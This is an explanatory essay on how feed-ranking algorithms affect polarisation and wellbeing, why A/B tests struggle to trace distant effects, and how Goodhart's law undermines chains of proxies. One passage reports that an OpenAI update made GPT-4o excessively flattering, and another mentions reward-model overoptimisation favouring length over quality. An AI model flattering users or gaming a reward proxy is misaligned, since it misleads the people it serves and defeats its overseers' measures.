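Researchers can't inspect everything that goes into a feed on X or Facebook. Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build feeds, so William Brady and colleagues wrote an engagement-based algorithm for it that resembled those of the large platforms. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* describes their experiment, which Nature published in May 2026. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, the researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to this feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified" one. The diversified feed demoted toxic posts and people who post very heavily, and promoted posts likely to start a constructive conversation.

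The engagement feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. This is better evidence about engagement ranking itself than anything from X, because the researchers knew exactly what their algorithm did.

The engagement feed also led users to think their network was more hostile to the opposing party and to underestimate how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. It did not significantly change how they posted, liked or shared.

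The diversified feed exposed people to less toxic content than the engagement feed did, and gave them a more accurate idea of what others found acceptable. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more. The university's account gives no margins of error, and Bluesky's users lean left. Reported enjoyment is also different from retention or revenue, so a company that sells advertising would still need to know whether people on the diversified feed kept coming back.

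### Why the results differ

Four of these studies report how people felt about the political parties.

| Experiment | Starting feed | Change | Length | Effect on feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithmic | Chronological feed | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological | X's algorithm | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithmic | Chronological feed | 7 weeks | None detected |
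| Piccardi and colleagues | Algorithmic | Fewer hostile posts | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Algorithmic | More hostile posts | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Algorithmic | Five alternative rankers | Up to 6 months | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller |

Switching people between the full algorithm and a chronological feed had no detectable effect on these feelings, but selecting posts for their tone or content did. Much of this difference could be due to how much hostile material each change removed. On Facebook, uncivil posts made up 3.2 per cent of the feed, and the chronological feed cut them by 43 per cent, or about 1.4 percentage points. Piccardi and colleagues removed 91 per cent of hostile posts, which had made up 10.6 per cent of the feed. That is about 9.7 points, or seven times as much. If the effect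 were proportional, and if the two studies' definitions of hostility were comparable, Facebook's change would have warmed people towards the other party by about 0.3 degrees, which would be hard to detect in an ordinary survey. The chronological feed also contained more political and untrustworthy content, which could have offset any warming.

X also carries far more politics than Facebook. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, about half the posts on X's algorithmic feed were political, compared with 13.5 per cent for Facebook in 2020. An algorithm that favours one political side can therefore affect more of what users see on X.

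The effect on policy opinions depends on whether people start with the algorithm on or off. Guess and colleagues only switched it off, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they did this, so the two studies agree where they overlap. The effects on X appeared only when people started using the algorithm, which nobody did in the Facebook experiment. They also appeared on topical questions, such as the investigations into Trump, which were recent news in 2023. People had presumably thought less about these investigations than about the party they had supported for decades.

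Hostile posts made people feel colder towards the other party within a week, and Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm selected more hostile posts than a chronological feed did. Switching that algorithm on should then increase polarisation, yet Gauthier and colleagues found no increase after seven weeks. Perhaps the algorithm adds too few hostile posts to matter, or people get used to them. X also changed between early 2023, when Milli and colleagues collected their tweets, and the summer of 2024. An experiment that moved hostile posts up or down for seven weeks, with a weekly survey, would help to decide between these explanations. It would still change only the participants' feeds, not those of their friends, journalists or politicians.

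### Influence and harm

A change of opinion is not in itself a loss. People who switched to X's algorithm gave more priority to inflation, immigration and crime, and whether that is an improvement depends on one's politics. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on participants' wellbeing. It is reasonable to object that a private company shouldn't be able to shift public opinion by several percentage points without anyone having asked it to, but that objection concerns power and would apply equally if the shift had been to the left. Seeing fewer posts from news organisations could harm people more directly by leaving them less informed, but the study's main outcomes did not include political knowledge.

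Piccardi and colleagues come closer to showing a loss of welfare. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw more hostile posts rated themselves about 5 points angrier and 4 points sadder on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer rated themselves less angry and less sad by similar amounts. In the survey at the end of the study, neither group's reported emotions differed significantly from those of its control group. A few minutes of anger is a small harm, though heavy users may experience it every day.

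Researchers disagree more about whether colder feelings towards the other party count as harm. Many political scientists link affective polarisation to lower social trust and weaker support for democratic norms, but Stray and colleagues acknowledge that others find little evidence linking it to undemocratic attitudes or violence. In their own experiment, polarisation fell and trust in other people rose slightly, while support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

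The Bluesky result is easier to classify, because misjudging what other people find acceptable is an error whatever one's politics. The damage is harder to judge, because the misjudgment did not change how people behaved on the network.

The Facebook experiment found no harm to users' attitudes from the algorithm. The algorithmic feed also showed less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, partly because of the emergency measures.

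Ranking that is better for society may also be slightly worse for users. Across Stray and colleagues' five rankers, an index of how people rated their recent experiences on social media fell by 0.038 SD. The fall came mainly from the ranker that added news and from another that showed people posts contradicting political stereotypes. Adding news was also one of the two most effective ways to reduce polarisation, lowering it by 0.044 SD. The other, promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones, lowered it by 0.042 SD with no significant fall in the experience index.

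## Why is it hard to trace a distant effect to one model?

In the experiments on Facebook, X and Bluesky, researchers chose how to change the feeds, then looked for differences among a few thousand volunteers. It is harder for a company to find out how one of its own models affects revenue or public debate. A change in a year's bookings at Booking.com could have come from any of its 150 or so models, from several in combination, or from an outside cause such as the weather.

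### How many users a small effect needs

An A/B test compares two averages, and these would differ slightly by chance even if both groups used the same version. A common rule of thumb gives the number of users a test needs:

users per group ≈ 16 × variance / effect²

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, measures how much individual users differ. The effect is the difference in averages that the company hopes to detect. With this many users, the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance.

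Suppose each user sees one item, the CTR is 5 per cent, and a new model raises it by a relative 2 per cent, to 5.1 per cent. The variance of a single click is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the effect is 0.001. The test therefore needs 16 × 0.0475 / 0.001² = 760,000 users per group, which a large website can manage.

Revenue is much noisier, because most users spend nothing and a few spend a lot. Suppose the average is $1 per user and the standard deviation is $10, so the variance is 100. To detect a rise of 0.5 per cent, or half a cent, the test needs 16 × 100 / 0.005² = 64 million users per group, which is more than most companies have.

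Effects also tend to shrink with distance, and halving an effect quadruples the number of users needed to detect it. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Facebook experiment that gave a random 2 per cent of content producers wider distribution among their followers. Compared with another random 2 per cent, they received 26 per cent more likes and 9 per cent more comments, but posted only 0.19 per cent more. The effect on likes was about 137 times as large as the effect on posting, so if likes and posts were equally variable relative to their averages, detecting the effect on posting would take nearly 19,000 times as many producers. Facebook wanted more posts only because other users might enjoy them, and that effect is a step further away.

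Political attitudes raise the same difficulty. In the test of five alternative rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. By the rule of thumb, a plain comparison would need 16 / 0.027², or about 22,000 people per group, but the whole study had 9,386. Researchers need fewer people if they adjust for the answers people gave before the experiment, but such small effects help explain why so many of these estimates have intervals that nearly reach zero.

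Many small gains can therefore add up to an important one even when each is too small to detect. Suppose a company makes 20 changes in a year, each of which raises revenue by 0.1 per cent. Together they raise it by about 2 per cent. But with revenue as variable as in the earlier example, a test would need 1.6 billion users per group to detect any one of them.

### When the control group changes too

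An A/B test assumes that giving one user the new version does not affect other users' outcomes. When it does, which statisticians call interference, the difference between the groups no longer measures what would happen if everyone got the new version, and adding more users to the test does not fix this.

*A Bias Correction Approach for Interference in Ranking Experiments* (Goli, Lambrecht and Yoganarasimhan, 2022) illustrates this with a booking site that has two users and three hotels, each with one free room. Algorithm 1 lists the hotels as A, B, C, and algorithm 2 lists them as C, B, A. A user wants to book the top hotel on the list with probability 1/2, the middle hotel with probability 1/4 and the bottom hotel with probability 1/8. In the A/B test, each algorithm serves one user.

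| | Bookings per user of algorithm 1 in the test | Bookings per user if both users have algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | 0.469 | 0.375 |
| Hotel B | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| Hotel C | 0.094 | 0.117 |
| Total | 0.781 | 0.711 |

In the test, the user with algorithm 1 has little competition for hotel A, because the user with algorithm 2 sees it at the bottom of the list. Once both users have algorithm 1, they compete for the same room, so the test overstates bookings by about 10 per cent. Algorithm 2 reverses the ranking, and the test overstates its bookings by the same amount. The test therefore correctly finds that the two algorithms are equally good, but whichever one the company launches, it will sell fewer rooms than it did during the test.

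Goli and colleagues then studied a real hotel-booking site, which tested a ranking algorithm called Genesis against a changing set of other algorithms between July 2014 and January 2015. Genesis's results depended on how many users had it, which should not have happened without interference. The researchers trained neural networks to predict each hotel's clicks and bookings, partly from the gap between its rank under Genesis and its overall rank across all the algorithms tested. They set this gap to zero to estimate what would happen if every user had Genesis.

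By this standard, the A/B figures in the second-to-last experiment were 15 per cent too high for clicks and 29 per cent too high for bookings. In the last experiment, where many more users had Genesis, the figure for clicks was 3 per cent too low and the figure for bookings was 10.5 per cent too high. The larger error for bookings makes sense if rooms were running out, since a full hotel can still attract clicks. But the site never gave Genesis to everyone, so the researchers had to measure these errors against a model's prediction rather than an actual outcome.

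Test groups can interfere with each other even when hotels have plenty of rooms. Hotels may raise prices when an algorithm sends them more customers, and users in both groups then pay more. An algorithm that ranks hotels by total bookings will also respond to bookings that the other algorithm produced. Goli and colleagues cite an eBay study in which promotional emails helped recipients win auctions, often beating bidders in the control group, which put the estimated effect off by a factor of two. The Facebook experiment on content producers has a similar limit because feed space is scarce. Facebook could move 2 per cent of producers up the feed, but not all of them.

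For many effects on society, no untreated group exists. Suppose a feed algorithm rewards angry campaigning and candidates become angrier in response. Voters in the control group have a chronological feed, but they see the same candidates, read the same newspapers and talk to friends who use the algorithm. An A/B test subtracts one group's average from the other's, so anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. A test that finds no difference therefore can't distinguish an algorithm that had no effect on politics from one that had a large effect on everyone equally.

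The same applies to norms about what is acceptable to say, and to markets in which publishers write headlines to suit the algorithm that serves most readers. The effect on one person can even be the opposite of the effect on everyone. An experiment that removed one American student at a time from TikTok would have made the app look good for its users, although students would, on average, have paid for everyone to leave together.

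### Two good models that do harm together

Even with a perfect experiment, a company may not be able to determine how much credit to give one model. Suppose a news app has one model that decides when to send notifications and another that writes tempting headlines for them. Either model alone adds $1 million to annual profit, but together they irritate so many readers that profit is $1 million lower than it would be with neither.

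If a team tests the notification model on its own, it will estimate the model's effect on profit as +$1 million. If the team instead removes the notification model while the headline model keeps running, profit will rise from −$1 million to +$1 million, and the team will estimate the notification model's effect as −$2 million.

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. Here, it averages a model's contribution over every order in which the company could have added the models. The notification model contributes +$1 million if it comes first and −$2 million if it comes second, so its Shapley value is (1 − 2) / 2 = −$0.5 million. The headline model has the same value, and the two add up to the actual loss of $1 million.

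All three answers are defensible because they suit different decisions. A company that has no headline model and is deciding whether to send notifications should use +$1 million. A company that already runs both models and may drop one should use −$2 million. The Shapley value is useful for sharing the loss between two teams, but it is a poor guide to which models to keep. Both models have negative Shapley values, so a manager might shut down both. That would return profit to its starting level, whereas shutting down only one would leave profit $1 million above that level.

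An ordinary A/B test can give yet another answer, because its result depends on how many users have the other model. If a random half of users get tempting headlines, a test of the notification model averages its effect without them (+$1 million) and with them (−$2 million), which gives −$0.5 million when scaled up to the whole app. If only a tenth of users get them, a test of the same notification model gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = +$0.7 million.

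A company with two models can test all four combinations, with each one on or off, but Booking.com's 150 models form 11,175 pairs and about 10⁴⁵ combinations. Even for one pair, estimating how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate effects takes about four times as many users as estimating an equally large effect of one model, because the comparison involves four smaller groups instead of two. Companies therefore test most changes one at a time and can miss harmful combinations. OpenAI suspected that this had happened in April 2025, when it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial into an update, which made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering.

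Removing a model may also not undo its effects. On X, turning on the algorithm shifted some political opinions, but turning it off did not shift them back.

### Models that change their own data

Two models can affect each other even if no engineer has connected them. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google call this a hidden feedback loop. Their example is a web page where one system selects products and another selects related reviews. If the reviews improve, people click on different products, and the product system learns from those clicks. Its recommendations then change which reviews people read. The product team may see its results shift even though nobody has changed its model.

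A model can also affect its own later predictions. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, by Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, gives the example of a search engine that tries to identify "newsy" results and learns from past data that they have a high click-through rate. It begins to feature results that it predicts are newsy. Featured results get more clicks, so the model rates them as newsier still and the search engine features them more.

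The obvious way to check for such a loop is to turn the model off, but in a large system it may not be clear what the rest of the software should do without it. The method Wager and colleagues proposed in 2014 instead adds a small amount of random noise to each prediction. The noise comes from a random-number generator, so it has no other connection with the world. If tomorrow's predictions rise and fall with today's noise, the model's output must be affecting its own input. In the simplest case,

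tomorrow's prediction = what it would have been without the noise + β × today's noise.

A value of 0.3 for β means that an accidental increase of 0.1 in today's prediction raises tomorrow's by 0.03. Engineers can estimate β by ordinary regression, with a standard error of roughly

(standard deviation of tomorrow's predictions) / (standard deviation of the noise × √n),

where n is the number of predictions. With 50,000 predictions whose standard deviation is 1, and noise of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.045, so the test would often miss a loop with a β below 0.1. More noise would make it more sensitive but would also make the product worse. A better option is to use today's prediction to work out what tomorrow's should be, and look only at the remainder. If the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error falls to about 0.009.

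Wager and colleagues tried a more general version, which allows for non-linear feedback, on a classifier in a live search engine. However, they created the feedback by altering historical logs, so the trial did not find a loop that had arisen naturally. The method is designed to show that a loop exists, not to identify which other systems the loop passes through or how it affects the search engine's users.

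Perdomo and colleagues gave this kind of problem a general theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. Suppose a search result would get a CTR of 2 per cent without any promotion, and each percentage point of predicted CTR earns it a more prominent place that adds half a point to its actual CTR:

actual CTR = 2 + 0.5 × predicted CTR

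A model trained before the promotion predicts a CTR of 2 per cent, but the actual CTR is 3 per cent. After retraining on the new data, the model predicts 3 per cent and the actual CTR is 3.5 per cent. Further rounds bring both figures towards 4 per cent, where they agree. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at that point performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model.

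At that point the forecast is perfectly accurate, but half of the clicks occur only because of it. You couldn't detect this from the model's error rate. The forecast settles because each round of retraining changes it by only half as much as the round before. If each extra point of predicted CTR raised actual CTR by a full point or more, retraining would keep raising the forecast until something else stopped it. A stable model also may not be the best one available, since another model would produce different data and might predict those data better.

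Past data may not show how large such effects will be, however much of it a company collects. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves this for a simple case in which

outcome = signal + β × action + noise.

The action is whatever someone does because of the forecast, such as buying shares or promoting a video. If the data come from a time when nobody acted on the forecasts, the action was always zero, so the data are compatible with any value of β. Suppose the forecaster predicts the signal exactly, the action equals the forecast, and the signal and noise have variances of 1 and 0.25. The mean squared error on past data is then 0.25 whatever β is. After deployment, it is 0.25 if β is 0, 0.5 if β is about 0.5, and 1.25 if β is −1.

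Feedback can also reverse the ranking of two forecasters, so a team that chooses between them by offline score can pick the worse one. Schmitt compares a forecaster that predicts the whole signal with a cautious one that predicts a quarter of it. With the same noise, the full forecaster has an error of 0.25 on past data and the cautious one has an error of 0.81. But if β is −1, as when so many traders buy on a forecast that they use up the expected gain, their errors after deployment are 1.25 and 0.50, respectively.

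This impossibility result is another reason why offline scores may not predict online results, but it is a mathematical result about a one-step linear model, with financial markets as its main example, and doesn't show that feedback is usually large. Schmitt also proves that past data are a good guide when actions barely affect outcomes, and that engineers can estimate β once actions vary at random. Actions do vary at random in A/B test logs, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to them in the same way.

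### What makes tracing easier

A company can measure the combined effect of many small changes with a long-term holdout, a random group of users who keep the old version for months or years while everyone else gets each new launch. The Facebook users who have seen almost no ads since 2013 are an example. If nearly everyone else is in the comparison group, almost all the sampling error comes from the holdout, and the 16 in the rule of thumb falls to about 8. Detecting the 2 per cent revenue gain from all 20 changes together would then take a holdout of 8 × 100 / 0.02² = 2 million users, far fewer than the 1.6 billion per group needed to test a single change.

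The holdout does not show which of the 20 changes mattered, and its users still live among people who have the new version. To measure effects that spread between people, a company can randomise whole groups, such as cities or schools, so that most of a person's contacts get the same treatment.

Randomising groups makes noise worse, because people in the same city resemble one another and each extra person adds less information. The usual correction divides the number of users by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members. With 100 cities of 10,000 users each and a correlation of only 0.01, a million users provide about as much information as 9,900 independent ones. The groups must also be separate, but people in Leeds and Lyon may compete for the same hotel room in Rome. Goli and colleagues thought such separation impractical for their travel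 site.

One way to estimate the effect of a full launch is to combine observations from past experiments. In an example with three hotels, a test comparing two algorithms gave the right answer for hotel B because both algorithms put it in the same position. Across enough experiments, most hotels will at some point have had an overall rank close to the one they would have if everyone used the new algorithm, and those are the observations to combine. The method needs a long series of experiments that all include the same algorithm, and it can't evaluate an algorithm that the site has never run.

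Staggered launches are often easier to arrange. A company introduces a model in some markets first, ideally chosen at random, and compares them with markets that are still waiting. This can detect changes in prices or in what local publishers write. But the comparison ends when the last market gets the model, so it will miss effects that appear only after the launch is complete. It also can't capture effects that spread across markets, such as a change in how national politicians campaign.

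### How the law deals with the problem

Regulators and courts can often avoid the question of which model did what by judging the design of a service as a whole. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" arising from how their services, including their algorithms, are designed and run. These include risks to elections and to users' mental health. In *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that the Act makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users". Because the Act covers effects that platforms can have, a company can break it by failing to assess or reduce a risk, even if nobody can show that a particular ranker made a particular teenager ill.

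Virkkunen was commenting on the Commission's February 2026 preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll, breached the Act. In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Facebook and Instagram. In September a spokesperson said the Commission had received no offer good enough to close the case (Eunews, 2026).

In November the Commission turned to TikTok's recommender system. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, its preliminary view is that the feed can draw people who watch videos about sadness or body image into seeing more and more of them, partly because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' requests to see less. The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal and test the algorithm regularly. This objection is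 much more specific than one to the whole service, but the Commission still doesn't have to estimate how much harm the use of viewing time has caused. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

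The Straits Times' *Why social media giants are on trial in the US* (2026) explains that American plaintiffs are also targeting how the platforms work, not the content users see. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who blamed them for her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia. Under California law, negligence generally has to be a substantial factor in the harm, but not the only cause. A jury can therefore hold a company liable without working out how much of the harm came from the ranking algorithm and how much from autoplay.

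In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). A second Los Angeles trial, over claims by two teenagers, produced no verdict. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled when Snap reached settlements during jury selection in early November (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

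The largest case also ended in a settlement, eight days after 29 states went to trial against Meta in Oakland on 18 August. The states alleged that Meta had knowingly designed features to encourage compulsive use by young people and had misled the public about safety. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the sum at $17.1 billion, while *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory.

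These outcomes are weak evidence about cause and effect. The Los Angeles verdict concerned one woman, and companies settle partly to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. Meta still denies that it designed its platforms to addict young people. It agreed to change Instagram and Facebook as part of its settlements with the states, but those changes may reveal little about which features do harm. The settlements cover nearly the whole country, so unless Meta introduces the changes at different times in different places, researchers will have few unaffected American teenagers to use as a comparison.

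## What does Goodhart's law imply for a chain of proxies?

Distant effects are hard to trace, so companies optimise quantities near the start of the chain and hope that revenue and users' welfare will follow. Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that they will, even if every link in the chain looked sound beforehand. The law covers several kinds of failure, some of which only make the gains smaller than expected, while others cause losses.

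### Two wordings of the law

The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) attributes this version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Strathern with popularising it.

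Both wordings concern the link between the measure and the goal, and neither implies that performance on the goal gets worse. If clicks used to predict subscriptions and no longer do, the law has held, whether subscriptions have risen, stalled or fallen. A publisher will care mainly about what happened to subscriptions.

### Four ways to break the link

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. Its examples are about subjects such as wind speeds and school tests, but each mechanism has a counterpart in optimising clicks.

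In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a lot of noise. Suppose an editor tries 100 headlines, and half of the variation in their CTRs comes from readers' interest and half from luck. If the winner's CTR is 2 percentage points above average, the editor should expect only about 1 point of that lead to reflect interest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that a statistician can remove the predictable overestimate by adjusting each estimate towards the average. But if all the headlines' CTRs are equally noisy, the adjustment doesn't change their order, so the editor picks the same headline.

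In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. Suppose the value of a headline to readers is 10c − c², where c is its CTR in per cent. As the CTR goes from 1 to 3 per cent, the value rises from 9 to 21, and a straight line fits well. Extending that line to a CTR of 10 per cent gives a value of 63, but the actual value is 0, perhaps because only misleading headlines attract so many clicks. Demski and Garrabrant warn that mild optimisation may give no sign of this problem.

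Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal tend to rise together, but raising the proxy directly does not raise the goal. On a news site, important stories may attract both clicks and subscriptions. An editor who labels routine stories "breaking" will get more clicks, but the stories are no more important, so subscriptions stay the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example, in which longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative, but selecting for length makes answers longer without making them better.

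In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure for their own ends. If a site pays writers by the click, some will buy fake clicks. The site's click data may have been an accurate guide to good writing until writers learned how the site used it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, which may not be true, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

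According to Demski and Garrabrant, the mechanisms tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial as optimisation gets stronger. A team that has dealt with noise in its click data may therefore face a different problem when it builds a better ranker.

### Why good links can make a bad chain

A chain of proxies can fail even if each measure is positively correlated with the next. Suppose that, across the models a company could launch, clicks have a correlation of 0.6 with revenue, and revenue has a correlation of 0.6 with users' welfare. Models with more clicks aren't necessarily better for users, even on average, because two positive correlations don't guarantee a third, as Safer and Watson (2008) explain in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*.

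Good Morning America takes a real example from a 2001 article on baseball by Langford, Schwertman and Owens. Among New York Yankees players with more than 300 turns at bat, those who hit more triples tended to have more hits overall, and those with more hits tended to have more home runs. Yet triples and home runs were negatively correlated, plausibly because fast runners tend to hit more triples and powerful hitters more home runs.

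If r₁ is the correlation of clicks with revenue and r₂ is the correlation of revenue with welfare, the lowest possible correlation of clicks with welfare, as given in *When is correlation transitive*, is

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

Replacing the minus sign before the square root with a plus gives the highest possible correlation. If both correlations are 0.6, the limits are 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 and 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The correlation between clicks and welfare could therefore be anywhere from weakly negative to perfect.

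To see where the formula comes from, divide clicks into a part that varies with revenue and a remainder that doesn't, and do the same for welfare. If s is the correlation between the two remainders, then

correlation of clicks with welfare = r₁r₂ + s√((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

When the remainders are unrelated, s is 0 and the correlation is 0.36. But outrage, for instance, may attract clicks that bring no revenue, and it may also upset people in ways that don't affect revenue. It would then push the two remainders in opposite directions. In this example, the correlation between clicks and welfare becomes negative once s falls below about −0.56.

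The correlation of clicks with welfare is certain to be positive only if r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1, a condition that R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* derives. Here the sum is only 0.72. Two equal correlations would each have to exceed about 0.71, and three equal correlations, in a chain from offline score to clicks, revenue and welfare, would each have to exceed about 0.87. At Booking.com, the correlation between gains in offline scores and gains in business metrics was about −0.1.

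The correlation can still be positive when this condition fails. *When is correlation transitive* argues that it tends to be positive if the variables are "generic", meaning that they have no special relationship beyond the known correlations. A company with no other information could reasonably start by assuming a positive correlation, but that assumption is less safe if the items that get clicks without bringing in revenue share a feature, such as outrage, that readers come to regret.

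These correlations must be measured across the effects of different models rather than across users, because hidden traits such as free time can affect both clicks and spending.

### Picking the best of 100

Suppose the company tests several candidate models and launches the one with the most clicks. Suppose also that clicks, revenue and welfare follow a joint normal distribution across the candidates. The table gives each in standard deviations above the candidates' average. With 100 candidates, the winner will on average be about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean for clicks. Its expected revenue and welfare, in the same units, are each 2.51 times that measure's correlation with clicks.

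| Expected result for the winner | Correlation with clicks | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.85 |
| Revenue | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.50 | 2.31 |
| Welfare, if clicks matter only through revenue | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.39 |
| Welfare, at the lower bound | −0.28 | −0.43 | −0.70 | −1.08 |

If clicks matter only through revenue, then once we know a model's revenue, knowing its clicks doesn't help us predict welfare. In that case the benefit shrinks at each step, from 2.51 for clicks to 1.50 for revenue to 0.90 for welfare, but the company and its users both gain. At the lower bound, clicks and revenue rise while users lose, and the winning model would be worse for users than the average candidate about three times in four. As in the surrogate paradox, the result is harmful even though both links are positive.

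No row changes sign from left to right. Under normal distributions, choosing among more candidates enlarges the existing effect. Further selection therefore never harms users if clicks and welfare are positively correlated, and harms them from the start if the correlation is negative. A proxy can help at first and harm later only if the normal model is wrong in some way.

### When rare errors take over

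The assumption that very large errors almost never happen may be wrong. In an invented example, the quality of a site's items is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Clicks track quality perfectly, except that one item in a thousand gets a burst of clicks for some other reason, such as a link from a celebrity. The bursts vary widely in size, and even the smallest adds more clicks than any difference in quality could.

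| The site picks the most-clicked of | Average quality if bursts are unrelated to quality | Average quality if only the worst tenth of items get bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 item | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 items | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 100 items | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 items | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 items | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Among 100 items there is usually no burst, so the most-clicked item is very good. Among 10,000 there is nearly always one, and the site picks an item because of its burst. If bursts are unrelated to quality, the site does no better or worse than if it had picked at random. It does worse than random only if bad items are more likely to have bursts, as they might be if false rumours spread faster than careful reports.

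El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove general results about how a goal G changes as selection on a measure M gets stricter, where M = G + ξ and ξ is the error. Most of their results assume that the error is independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed, the goal keeps improving. If the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, where large values are somewhat more common than in a normal distribution, the goal levels off. If the errors follow a power law, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible, the goal rises and then falls back to its unselected average. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, meaning that its extreme values are more common, strict selection continues to work well, because a huge score is then more likely to reflect a huge success than a huge error.

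For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. Beyond it, stricter selection may start to reduce how well the goal is met, though the result is not necessarily worse than a random choice. With a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, picking fewer than about the top 14 per cent can be counter-productive. Picking the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the normal example, a correlation of 0.6 was enough for the best of 100 to be a clear improvement.

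When a proxy's error depends on the goal, the results can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but large errors are most common when the goal is very low. Selecting more strictly on the proxy then makes the goal's expected value fall without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence. In one of their two cases, the goal and the error are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the error. Stricter selection then keeps raising the goal, even though the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates falls towards zero. They call this the benign version of the law. The regularity collapses, as in Goodhart's wording, but this does no damage. The result doesn't apply at the lower bound in the best-of-100 example, where the gap between clicks and users' welfare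 varies more than welfare does.

The other case is a single constructed example with a heavy-tailed error, in which large errors tend to occur when the goal is low. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal falls towards zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. The effect of selection therefore depends on which items have the large errors as well as on how heavy the tail is.

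El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender whose suggestions gradually change what its user wants. They scored 100,000 versions with a measure that underestimated this influence. Across all versions, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the version with the highest score gave a satisfaction of 986, while the best version gave 56,539. They don't regard this as strong evidence about real products, but it shows that a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee that the top-scoring version is close to the best.

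To apply these theorems, a company would need to know how the error in its proxy behaves at the extremes. It can't learn this from click data alone, because the error is the gap between clicks and a goal it hasn't measured. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users produces heavy tails, but they call this part of their discussion speculative.

### When goals compete for the same space

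Over-optimisation doesn't require rare errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a system in which several things people value use up the same limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of those things. One example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100.

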